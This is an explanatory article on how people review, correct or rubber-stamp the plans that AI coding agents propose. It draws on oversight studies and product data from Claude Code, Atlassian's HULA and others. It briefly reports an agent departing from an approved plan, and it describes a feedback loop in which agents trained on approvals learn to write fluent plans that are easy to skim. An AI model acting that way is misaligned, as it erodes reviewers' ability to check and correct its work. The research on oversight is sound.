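# Whether people read, correct or rubber-stamp the plans AI agents propose

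## What it means to review an agent's plan

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to pursue a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, running commands or filling in forms. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Many agents first write a plan, a list of the steps they propose to take, and wait for the user to approve it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent can study the code but can't change it until the user agrees. The user can then correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. How much this protects the user depends on whether they read the plan and correct its mistakes.

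### From request to finished work

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) gave developers the task of adding a trash folder to Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. Deleted bookmarks had to move to the trash and stay out of search results. Users had to be able to restore them with their tags and lists intact or delete them permanently.

The agent first opens the files that handle bookmarks and traces how the database, the interface and the search system connect. Then it writes its plan, before changing any code. It might propose to mark each deleted bookmark with a date instead of erasing its record, to filter marked bookmarks out of every list and search, and to build a trash page with two buttons.

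The user then has to respond, most simply by approving the plan. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the documentation page for Claude Code, a user who approves can let a second model check the agent's later actions or can still review each edit. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it, or refuse it for now and tell the agent what to change. After a refusal, the agent revises the plan and presents it again, and this repeats until the user approves or gives up.

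Reviewers' options vary between tools. Waypoint, the review tool that Felder and colleagues built, lets a developer comment on a specific passage, reject a single assumption or add a test that the finished work must pass. One developer used the review to set a 30-day limit on the trash, with a display of the days remaining. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights, and users could add, delete, reword or split steps in its plans. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for shared work between people and agents, also allows a reviewer to abstain or pass the decision to someone else.

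Agents do not always follow a plan after it is approved. Another developer in the Karakeep study wanted the agent to route bookmark access through one shared module instead of changing 83 places in the code one by one. The accepted plan included the module. The agent created it but connected only one place to it and patched the others separately across 34 files, which a more careful review of the plan would not have revealed.

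A user who reviews finished work can read the changed lines and run the program, but by then the agent has already done the work and caused any side effects. A permission prompt comes earlier but covers only one action, such as running a command. A user can see that a command is harmless without knowing whether it serves a sensible design.

Reviewing the plan is one of several ways people check an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four kinds of oversight from interviews with 17 developers: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Plan review is part of joint planning, so a developer who spends little time on the plan may be relying on one of the other three.

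### Reading, correcting and rubber-stamping

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour. A user who is reading a plan may keep it on the screen for a while, scroll through it, open a file it mentions or ask a question about a step. Waypoint logged how long each section of a plan was in view. Such a log can show that someone had the opportunity to read a passage, but people can look at a passage without taking it in.

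Correcting is easier to observe. It means changing the plan so that the agent will do something different and better. A developer who only asks for shorter headings has engaged with the plan but not corrected it. Felder and colleagues made this distinction when they sorted their reviewers' requests by purpose, separating corrections to the software's behaviour from requests about the plan's structure or form.

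Rubber-stamping means approving a plan without the scrutiny that could have revealed a flaw. Sometimes it is obvious, as when a user accepts three pages two seconds after they appear. More often the evidence is ambiguous, because a user can miss a flaw without having rubber-stamped the plan. Suppose the trash plan overlooks a nightly job that purges old bookmarks. If the job is in a file that the plan never mentions, a diligent reader could miss the problem as easily as a careless one.

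### The measures

The *approval rate* is the share of proposed plans that users accept. If a user sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version, the rate is one in three when counted by version and one in one when counted by task. The button labels also affect what the rate measures. At Claude Code's approval prompt, the only way to say no is "No, keep planning", so a count of rejections there probably mixes outright refusals with requests for a small revision. Some approvals may even be accidental, since Anthropic warns that pressing Shift+Tab, the shortcut for leaving plan mode, at that prompt approves the plan.

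The *edit rate* is the share of plans that users change before approving them. It depends on which kinds of change are counted. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* has a field that records whether an edit refined the agent's decision or replaced it. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In the system that He and colleagues used, the agent turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action, so a step that described two actions could lose one of them. Splitting that step might allow the task to succeed while barely changing the plan's wording.

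*Review time* runs from when the user sees the plan to when they decide on it. Logs usually capture elapsed time, which can include a coffee break or the minutes the agent spends on a revision, so it can be much longer than the time the user spends paying attention to the plan. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of finished agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their reviews took longer, yet they wrote 22% fewer inline comments. Yu, Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the code waited longer in the queue and got less inspection.

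The *catch rate* is the share of flawed plans that users recognise as flawed. Calculating it requires knowing which plans are flawed, so experimenters plant the flaws themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) put one error into each of three AI-written plans for writing tasks: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. They compared participants' written feedback with the known error. This is a stricter test than counting rejections, because someone can reject a plan for its tone without noticing that a step is missing.

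A *false correction* changes or rejects something that was right. In the bookmark case, a reviewer might notice that "deleted" bookmarks stay in the database, mistake this for a bug and tell the agent to erase them, after which nobody can restore them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) account for this in their definition of effective oversight, which in its most demanding form must reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. Ghosh and colleagues use the related terms overreliance, for accepting flawed AI work, and underreliance, for rejecting sound work.

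*Calibrated trust* means trusting a plan when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. He and colleagues asked users whether they trusted that executing a plan would give a correct outcome, and had experts grade the plan from 1 to 5. The score for each plan is:

- 1, if the user answered yes and the grade was 5, or answered no and the grade was below 5
- 0, otherwise

The average over many plans is the share of answers in which trust or distrust was well placed. The cut-off is severe, because distrust counts as the right answer for any plan rated 4 or lower. A plan with one wrong detail gets a 4, so it is treated the same as a useless plan. The score also measures users' attitudes, which may not match their behaviour. A user may approve a plan while doubting it, perhaps because they would lose little by trying it.

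### Two users with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed. One user reads them carefully, catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 sound ones. Another rejects 20 plans at random and catches about 4 flawed ones. A third approves all 100.

| | Careful user | Random user | User who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
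| Catch rate | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Sound plans wrongly rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Flawed plans that go ahead | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 92 | 68 | 80 |

The careful user and the random user have identical approval rates, although the random user lets through four times as many flawed plans. The bottom row can also mislead, because the user who never looks is right more often than the one who rejects at random. This happens because most plans are sound. The catch rate has to be reported with the rate of false corrections, since anyone can catch 100% of flawed plans by rejecting everything.

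Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. Let H be the catch rate and F the share of sound plans wrongly rejected, and let z convert a proportion into its position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

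The first quantity, sensitivity, measures how well a person tells flawed plans from sound ones. It is about 2.5 for the careful user and 0 for the random one. The second, the criterion, measures how much evidence the person wants before objecting. With few planted flaws, a rate of exactly 0 or 1 is common and makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore recommends adding 0.5 to each count before dividing.

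People can change how much evidence they require for a judgment without becoming more or less accurate overall. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received an AI recommendation that was correct 70% of the time, and the rest received none. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. Judging sets of words is very different from reviewing software plans, but the result is a reason to distrust any single summary figure, including accuracy.

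A high approval rate is weak evidence that people rubber-stamp what an agent proposes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many of them click by reflex. It also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

### When a quick approval is reasonable

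Rubber-stamping describes a behaviour, and the behaviour is sometimes sensible. How readily a user should object depends on how common flaws are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out the standard rule for checking AI-assisted work. Applied to plans, it tells the user to object only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed plan as from a sound one, where

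β = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (stake in a sound plan ÷ stake in a flawed plan)

The stake in a sound plan is the value of approving it plus the loss from rejecting it. The stake in a flawed plan is the value of catching the flaw plus the loss from missing it. In the 100-plan example, with equal stakes, β is 4. If only one plan in a hundred were flawed, β would be 99, and approving almost everything would be correct. If the stake in a flawed plan were instead twenty times that in a sound one, β would fall from 4 to 0.2, and the user should object even when the plan looks more likely sound than not.

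The user's ability also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that a tendency to accept the advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is the better judge. Someone who has never seen the Karakeep code may do best to leave the plan unedited.

A short review can also be thorough. A developer who spent half an hour settling the design with the agent needs only a moment to confirm that the final version matches. Someone who knows the code well may spot a missing step in twenty seconds. Other users check later, while the agent works. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users stopped approving each step but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks.

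Developers can often skim an agent's plan and check the code later, because they can discard the code and start again, though a longer look at the plan might have saved time overall. Checking later works badly when the agent's actions have lasting effects. If a user skims the plan for a non-refundable flight and misses a wrong date, they will find the mistake too late to get their money back. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study of agents for ordinary users, recommends letting people review and edit plans before execution, especially where an agent could use up time, credentials or real-world opportunities before anyone could inspect its actions.

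## Why people might approve plans without reading them

Most theories that predict careless approval are older than AI agents and come from research on control rooms, cockpits, airport X-ray screening and computer security warnings. Reviewing a plan only partly resembles these tasks, so a theory that is well supported in its original setting can still be wrong about plans.

### Supervising a machine that usually works

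Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens when engineers automate an industrial process but leave an operator to watch it and take over if it fails. The operator loses skills and knowledge through lack of practice, and also loses track of what the process is doing. People who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for its current state. Someone who only monitors the plant has to work this out during the emergency.

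Engineers also automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. Bainbridge argued that because the operator can't follow every calculation, they can only judge whether the machine's decisions seem "acceptable". A developer who hasn't read the code behind the Karakeep trash folder is in much the same position. They can tell that the agent's plan is plausible, but not that it overlooks the nightly purge job. The theory predicts that people who still do the work themselves will catch more flaws than equally motivated people who have delegated it.

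Bainbridge based the argument on earlier studies and industrial examples rather than a new experiment, and not all of it applies to plans. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A plan arrives all at once and calls for a decision, so that limit has little bearing on a single review. Bainbridge's remark about logbooks is more relevant. Plants made operators record readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can presumably also approve a plan without noticing what is in it.

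Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and attributed such failures to how people divide their attention. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. In a typical experiment, participants handled several flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed more of its failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out. Both affect experts as well as novices. These findings predict that users will review plans least carefully after a long run of good ones, especially when they are busy with something else, such as a second agent.

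### Rare flaws

As agents improve, flawed plans become rarer, and research on visual search suggests that people may then miss a larger share of them. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials had one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

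*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not change significantly. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. In a leading explanation, people also stop searching sooner. Someone reviewing plans that rarely contain errors might therefore dismiss an odd step as harmless and stop reading before the end. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention.

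Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Users seldom learn straight away whether they were right to approve a plan, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in the laboratory. In some classification tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people widen their idea of what counts as a real case as such cases become rarer. Users of a very reliable agent could even begin to object to trivial things, which would produce more false corrections.

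Some of the extra misses would occur even with an ideal reviewer. In the standard signal detection model, the β rule from the previous section puts the best criterion at

c = ln β ÷ d′

Suppose a reviewer has the careful user's sensitivity of about 2.5 and weighs the two kinds of mistake equally. If 20 plans in 100 are flawed, β is 4, and a reviewer using the best criterion catches about 75% of the flawed plans. If only one in 100 is flawed, β is 99, and the same reviewer catches about 27%, with no loss of sensitivity. If misjudging a flawed plan then matters twenty times as much as misjudging a sound one, the best catch rate rises again to about 73%.

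A low catch rate for rare flaws is therefore poor evidence of carelessness unless it stays low when mistakes have serious consequences. People do seem to adjust somewhat, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets.

### The same prompt again

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs. The brain forms a model of what it has seen, compares each new instance with the model, and pays less attention if they match. The process is automatic, so people can habituate to a prompt without deciding to ignore it. The response partly recovers after a rest.

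Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested this with 102 students who installed and ranked phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the students saw a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. They had been told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on those four. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The rejection rate for risky apps fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

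The gap between 55% and 76% is better evidence for habituation than the overall decline, part of which could be reasonable learning. The study used only safe apps, so a student who installed a "risky" one suffered no harm and might have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. Both groups had the same experience of the apps, so this learning doesn't explain why the design of the warning mattered.

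Unlike these warnings, each plan has new content. But the approval box around the plan stays the same, and a user may respond to the box before reading the text. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a security warning that people saw only once. The effect was stronger the more alike the two looked, and fatigue did not explain it. Someone who approves dozens of harmless commands a day might also approve a plan by reflex if the two prompts look alike.

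In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which most people have learned to click through.

### Plans that read well

A language model can write a clear, orderly plan even when the plan is bad. People tend to treat text that is easy to read as more likely to be true. With human authors this is often reasonable, because someone who has thought a problem through usually explains it better. Ease of reading is a much less useful sign when a model writes just as smoothly about files it hasn't read as about those it has.

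Presenting a plan as a numbered list may also make omissions harder to notice. A reader who checks seven steps in turn may find each one correct and miss that an eighth is needed. Anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first answer one sees, makes this worse, because someone who reads the agent's plan before thinking about the task is likely to look for problems within that plan rather than consider a different approach.

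The evidence for fluency as a cause is thinner than for rarity or habituation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Those people were reading answers to questions, not deciding whether an agent should act. A direct test would give reviewers polished and clumsy versions of the same flawed plan. If fluency matters, they should catch fewer flaws in the polished version.

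### Skimming as a sensible economy

All these theories treat light review as a failure. It may instead be a reasonable use of time. Suppose that p is the chance that a plan is flawed, g is how much careful reading adds to the chance of catching the flaw, L is the extra cost of finding it later, and r is the cost of reading carefully. Careful reading pays if

p × g × L > r

Suppose one plan in ten is flawed, and ten minutes of careful reading raises the chance of catching a flaw by 50 percentage points. If a missed flaw takes half an hour to fix, those ten minutes save an average of only a minute and a half of rework, so the user would do better to skim. Careful reading would save time overall only if a missed flaw took more than 200 minutes to deal with. A mistake in a prototype seldom takes that long, but the loss of customers' data easily could.

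Checking can also make results worse. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to the workload.

The difficulty for this account is that users have to estimate p and L, mainly from the failures they see. If a program crashes on its first run, an overconfident user learns of the mistake within minutes. The overlooked purge job might delete bookmarks for months before anyone complains, and each night without a complaint makes skimming seem safe. A user can thus weigh the risks and benefits of skimming sensibly and still read too little, because they underestimate the risks.

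*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tested whether light monitoring is efficient by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by this measure. This is some evidence against the idea that people monitor lightly because it is efficient, but it depends on the penalties the model assigns, and those would be very different for developers who can discard an agent's work with one command.

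### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". When agents do the work, users have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare alternatives or learn about the task, so their judgment weakens and they approve plans more readily. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on user approvals, and tired users approve anything fluent, the agent will learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, and users will scrutinize those even less.

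*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence comes from other people's research:

- An observational study of colonoscopy examined whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. It is the closest parallel, because these doctors also look for rare abnormalities, but an observational study can't rule out other causes.
- Brain recordings suggested weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This does not measure how well they find errors.
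- Developers in interviews and online posts described trouble staying engaged, and some felt distant from the code they had to review. Such reports show how the work feels, not how many flaws people miss.

None of this research tracks how many errors people catch over months of reviewing agents' plans. It also mostly concerns the effects of using AI rather than overseeing it, so the evidence doesn't fully support the slogan about oversight. A developer may learn much more about the code by reviewing plans closely than by approving everything.

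Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to think that reviewing agents is harder than judging search results, but it does not show that people get worse at reviewing them.

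An employer could watch for signs of rubber-stamping, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking questions when the stakes rise. However, faster reviews could equally mean that the reviewer has become more expert. Planting known errors in the plans is a more direct check, although Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

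### Predictions that separate the accounts

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and all of them are compatible with a high approval rate. They differ on other questions:

- **Does the catch rate fall with repetition?** Habituation predicts a fall even when flaws stay equally common and equally costly, with some recovery after a break. If skills are eroding, a night's rest should not help. The economy account predicts a fall only while users are learning that the agent is reliable or that its mistakes are cheap.
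- **Does scrutiny rise with the stakes?** If skimming is an economy, users should read a plan to delete a database far more closely than a plan to rename a button. A habituated user may not look long enough to notice the difference. A user who has lost the relevant skills may read for longer and still miss the flaw.
- **Do people who skim know that they skim?** Someone who is saving time on purpose should be able to name the parts they skipped. Habituation and fluency would more often leave people believing that they had read the plan properly. Their stated reasons are weaker evidence, since people can invent a good reason afterwards.
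- **Does presentation matter when the content stays the same?** A new look for the approval prompt should help habituated users, and rougher prose should help users whom fluency misleads. Neither should make much difference to someone who skims because mistakes are cheap.

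## What records from deployed products show

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic published both figures in August 2026, without a sample size or dates, in an article explaining why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. Something other than habit must influence how users respond to plans, because if they had learned to accept whatever an approval box contained, they would rarely reject plans either.

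The gap could exist even if users read plans no more attentively than commands, because a plan usually involves many decisions and a command only one, which gives users more to object to in a plan. Someone who objected to 3% of decisions, each independently of the others, would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39% of plans with 16 decisions.

The two figures may also cover different kinds of users. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had made the rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The users who still see prompts are therefore probably more careful than average, and the 3% may overstate how often a typical user would object. Most plans presumably come from a self-selected group too, the people who chose to turn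 on plan mode.

### What counts as a rejection

Anthropic's article does not define "reject". The best clue is in Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for companies that want to collect their own Claude Code usage records. In those records, a rejection means that the user chose "No" or dismissed the prompt without answering. The records probably treat decisions on plans the same way, because Anthropic lists ExitPlanMode, the tool the agent uses to submit a plan, among the tools that permission rules cover. Anthropic's internal count may follow a different rule.

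If it follows this one, the 39% includes many responses that are not refusals, since even a request for one small change goes through "No, keep planning". Anthropic also tells users to press Escape at the prompt to leave plan mode, which would probably count as a rejection too. But if a user opens the plan in a text editor, rewrites half of it and then approves it, that large correction probably counts as an acceptance.

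The rate could even be compatible with users approving a plan for every task. If they always requested revisions until they got a plan they liked, the 39 rejections for every 61 approvals would reflect frequent revision, at about 1.6 versions per accepted plan, and no outright refusals.

The 39% rejection rate is also not enough to calculate what share of flawed plans users catch. If 20 plans in 100 were flawed, the 39 rejected plans could include all 20 or none. At least 19 rejections would be of sound plans, but these need not be harmful mistakes, because reading a plan can make a user realise that they want something else. Anthropic did measure the catch rate for commands, in an experiment where 1,053 testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous ones, but the article has no such test for plans.

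### Atlassian's trial in 2024

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) covers an older deployment and tracks tasks beyond the approval of the plan. It describes HULA, a coding agent that Atlassian built into its task tracker, Jira, for its own staff. An engineer picked an issue, which is a written description of a task, and the agent listed the files it thought relevant. The engineer could correct this list. The agent then wrote a plan for changing each file, which the engineer could edit, send back with instructions or approve. The agent wrote code only after the plan was approved. If the engineer liked the code, they opened a pull request, which is a formal proposal to add the code to the shared codebase after colleagues review it.

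Atlassian offered HULA to 260 people in July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. They could have used it on more than 22,000 issues but tried it on 663.

| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage | Share of all 663 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asks for a plan | 663 | | 100% |
| Agent produces a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
| Engineer approves the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
| Agent produces code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
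| Engineer opens a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
| Colleagues merge the code | 56 | 59% | 8% |

Engineers using HULA stopped at the plan on 94 issues and at the code on 281. Only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. HULA used GPT-4, so its success rates don't show how well current agents perform, but the pattern of human decisions is still of interest.

The other 87% may include good plans that engineers were right to approve, since an agent can write poor code from a good plan. HULA also let engineers copy its code into their own branch, so some of that code may have been useful without appearing in the last two rows. The 94 issues that stopped at the plan are ambiguous as well, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted anyone who did not go on to the next step as having dropped out, whether they disliked the plan or forgot about it.

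In September 2024, they surveyed people who had used HULA to generate code at least once, and 109 of the 146 they invited replied. The shares who agreed with each statement about the plans were:

- 71%: the files were relevant to the issue.
- 62%: the files matched how the respondent would have approached it.
- 41%: the planned changes fitted the issue description.
- 36%: the planned changes matched how the respondent would have approached it.

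Respondents were thus much happier with the agent's choice of files than with the changes it proposed, but they may have overrated the choice of files. Before the trial, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ran the agent without human help on 369 issues that Atlassian's engineers had already resolved. On average, it found 30% of the files that the engineers had changed, and its list matched theirs exactly for 15% of issues. A list can contain only relevant files and still omit most of the necessary ones, and omissions are harder to notice. The comparison is loose, however, because engineers in the trial chose their own issues and could add detail that the agent lacked in the earlier test.

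### Why engineers approved plans they would not have written

The 82% approval rate is a share of issues, whereas the 36% is the share of survey respondents who said that, overall, the plans matched their own approach, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The survey also had a neutral option, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report little outright disagreement with the statements about planning, so many of the other 64% were probably neutral. However, the 36% may overstate agreement, because the survey left out anyone who had never got as far as code, and those people may have thought worst of the plans.

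Even so, some engineers must have approved plans that they would not have written. They may have corrected the plans first. HULA let engineers edit the plan, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues do not report how many did, and the survey asked about the plan as the agent generated it. An unfamiliar approach can also be good, but that can't be the whole explanation, because only 41% thought the planned changes fitted the issue.

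The low stakes of approval probably explain more. Approving a HULA plan committed the engineer only to waiting for the code, which they and then their colleagues would inspect before merging. So L in the earlier calculation, the extra loss from finding a flaw later, was small. A rough plan could also be worth pursuing to get a first draft. Only a third of respondents said the generated code solved their task without further work, but 61% said it was easy to understand and modify.

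The written comments fit the explanation that engineers sometimes discovered what was wrong with a plan by looking at the code. Fourteen people complained about the workflow, particularly the difficulty of going back to change the output of an earlier stage, and 17 asked for improvements to it, such as being able to move between planning and coding. The approval rate can be explained without rubber-stamping, though this evidence doesn't rule it out.

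### Why the two products' rates differ

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, while engineers using HULA did not approve 18%. Much of that difference could come from how plans are counted, because HULA's figure is per task and Anthropic's may count each version of a plan separately. For example, if engineers approved plans for 82 of 100 HULA tasks, abandoned the other 18, and sent back 34 earlier versions for revision, then 52 of 134 versions would not have been approved, or 39%.

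Once a plan is approved, Claude Code can start editing the user's files, whereas HULA's users had two more chances to stop, so Claude Code users have more reason to resolve their objections before approving. They may also save plan mode for difficult tasks, whereas HULA wrote a plan for every issue. Better models should have produced better plans and therefore fewer rejections, so they can't explain the difference unless people now ask for much harder things.

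A third product shows how much design can affect the approval rate. Google's command-line coding agent must reach an informal agreement with the user in the chat before it formally asks for approval, according to its documentation, *Gemini CLI planning tools*. Users who object will mostly do so in the chat, so nearly all the formal requests should be approved, even if every user reads every plan carefully.

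### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that follow one message from the user), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

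Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

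The trend has other possible explanations. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions in the next few months were unusually heavy users and may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that the rise in interruptions could also reflect harder tasks. Users who approve each action can object at the prompt instead of interrupting, so a low interruption rate among beginners doesn't mean they object less.

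The figures cover actions, so they don't show whether experienced users also spend less time on plans. These users might read the plan closely because they intend to leave the agent alone afterwards, or they might skip plan mode and rely on interrupting. Plans do seem more useful for larger tasks, because they condense many steps into something a person can still review. Anthropic estimated that, among requests from businesses and developers who build on its models, a human was involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on highly complex ones. One of its explanations is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

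Users do some of this review outside the approval prompt. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Users who have already made these choices may have little left to correct when they see the plan.

### Who makes the planning decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and credited it to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

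The study uses "planning" in a narrower sense than a plan mode does, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that people shape the agent's plans. In the bookmark example, keeping deleted items for 30 days would be a planning decision. Choosing which files to change so that searches leave those items out would be an execution decision, yet it would take up much of the written plan. Users can therefore make most of the planning decisions and still leave most of the written plan to the agent.

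A user who sets out every requirement in the first message and then approves the plan without reading it would score highly. The 70% figure also depends on who gets credit when the agent proposes an approach and the user merely agrees. If the user gets credit, the figure includes an unknown amount of rubber-stamping.

The study found that people who delegate the planning check in less often. When the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn. When the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, the agent took about eight. Sessions in which the user seemed expert at the task averaged 12 actions per message, against five for novices, and were about twice as likely to end in success that the researchers could verify, such as by passing tests. Long unsupervised runs are therefore not necessarily a sign of neglect, and experts may need to intervene less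 because their instructions are better. However, the link between expertise and success is partly built into the method, because the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

### Plans that developers save with their code

Some developers store the agent's plan alongside the code, where later changes to it are visible. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 public code repositories on GitHub for plans from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, and found 85 plans in 10 repositories. Developers had revised seven of the plans after first saving them. Each of the other 78 appeared in only one commit (a saved set of changes).

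The 8% revision rate is much lower than the 39% rejection rate, but it measures only changes made after review. A developer would normally correct the plan before approving it and save only the final version, so a heavily edited plan and an unread one would look the same in the records. The low rate suggests that developers rarely update a plan once work is under way, but it is not evidence that they accept plans unchanged.

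The sample is also very small and uneven. One repository, for Salesforce's programming tools, supplied 66 of the plans, and one developer contributed 64 of those, plus three more elsewhere. The search covered only folders with particular names. It found no Gemini CLI plans, as expected, since that tool keeps them in a temporary folder outside the repository.

The files are more useful as examples of what reviewers have to read. They averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the average plan takes nearly four minutes to read once, without opening any of the files it mentions. The most common sections covered steps for carrying out the work and appeared in 54 of the 85 plans. Only 40 plans had a section on how to test the result. Reviewers of the other 45 might have to notice for themselves that the plan gave no way to tell whether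 the work had succeeded.

### What the products log

The makers of coding agents collect a good deal of data about plan modes, but most of it measures how much people use them. In March 2026, GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* announced that companies could see how much their developers use plan mode in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, broken down by programming language and model. The announcement does not mention approvals, edits or rejections, so the metrics may not show whether developers ever change a plan.

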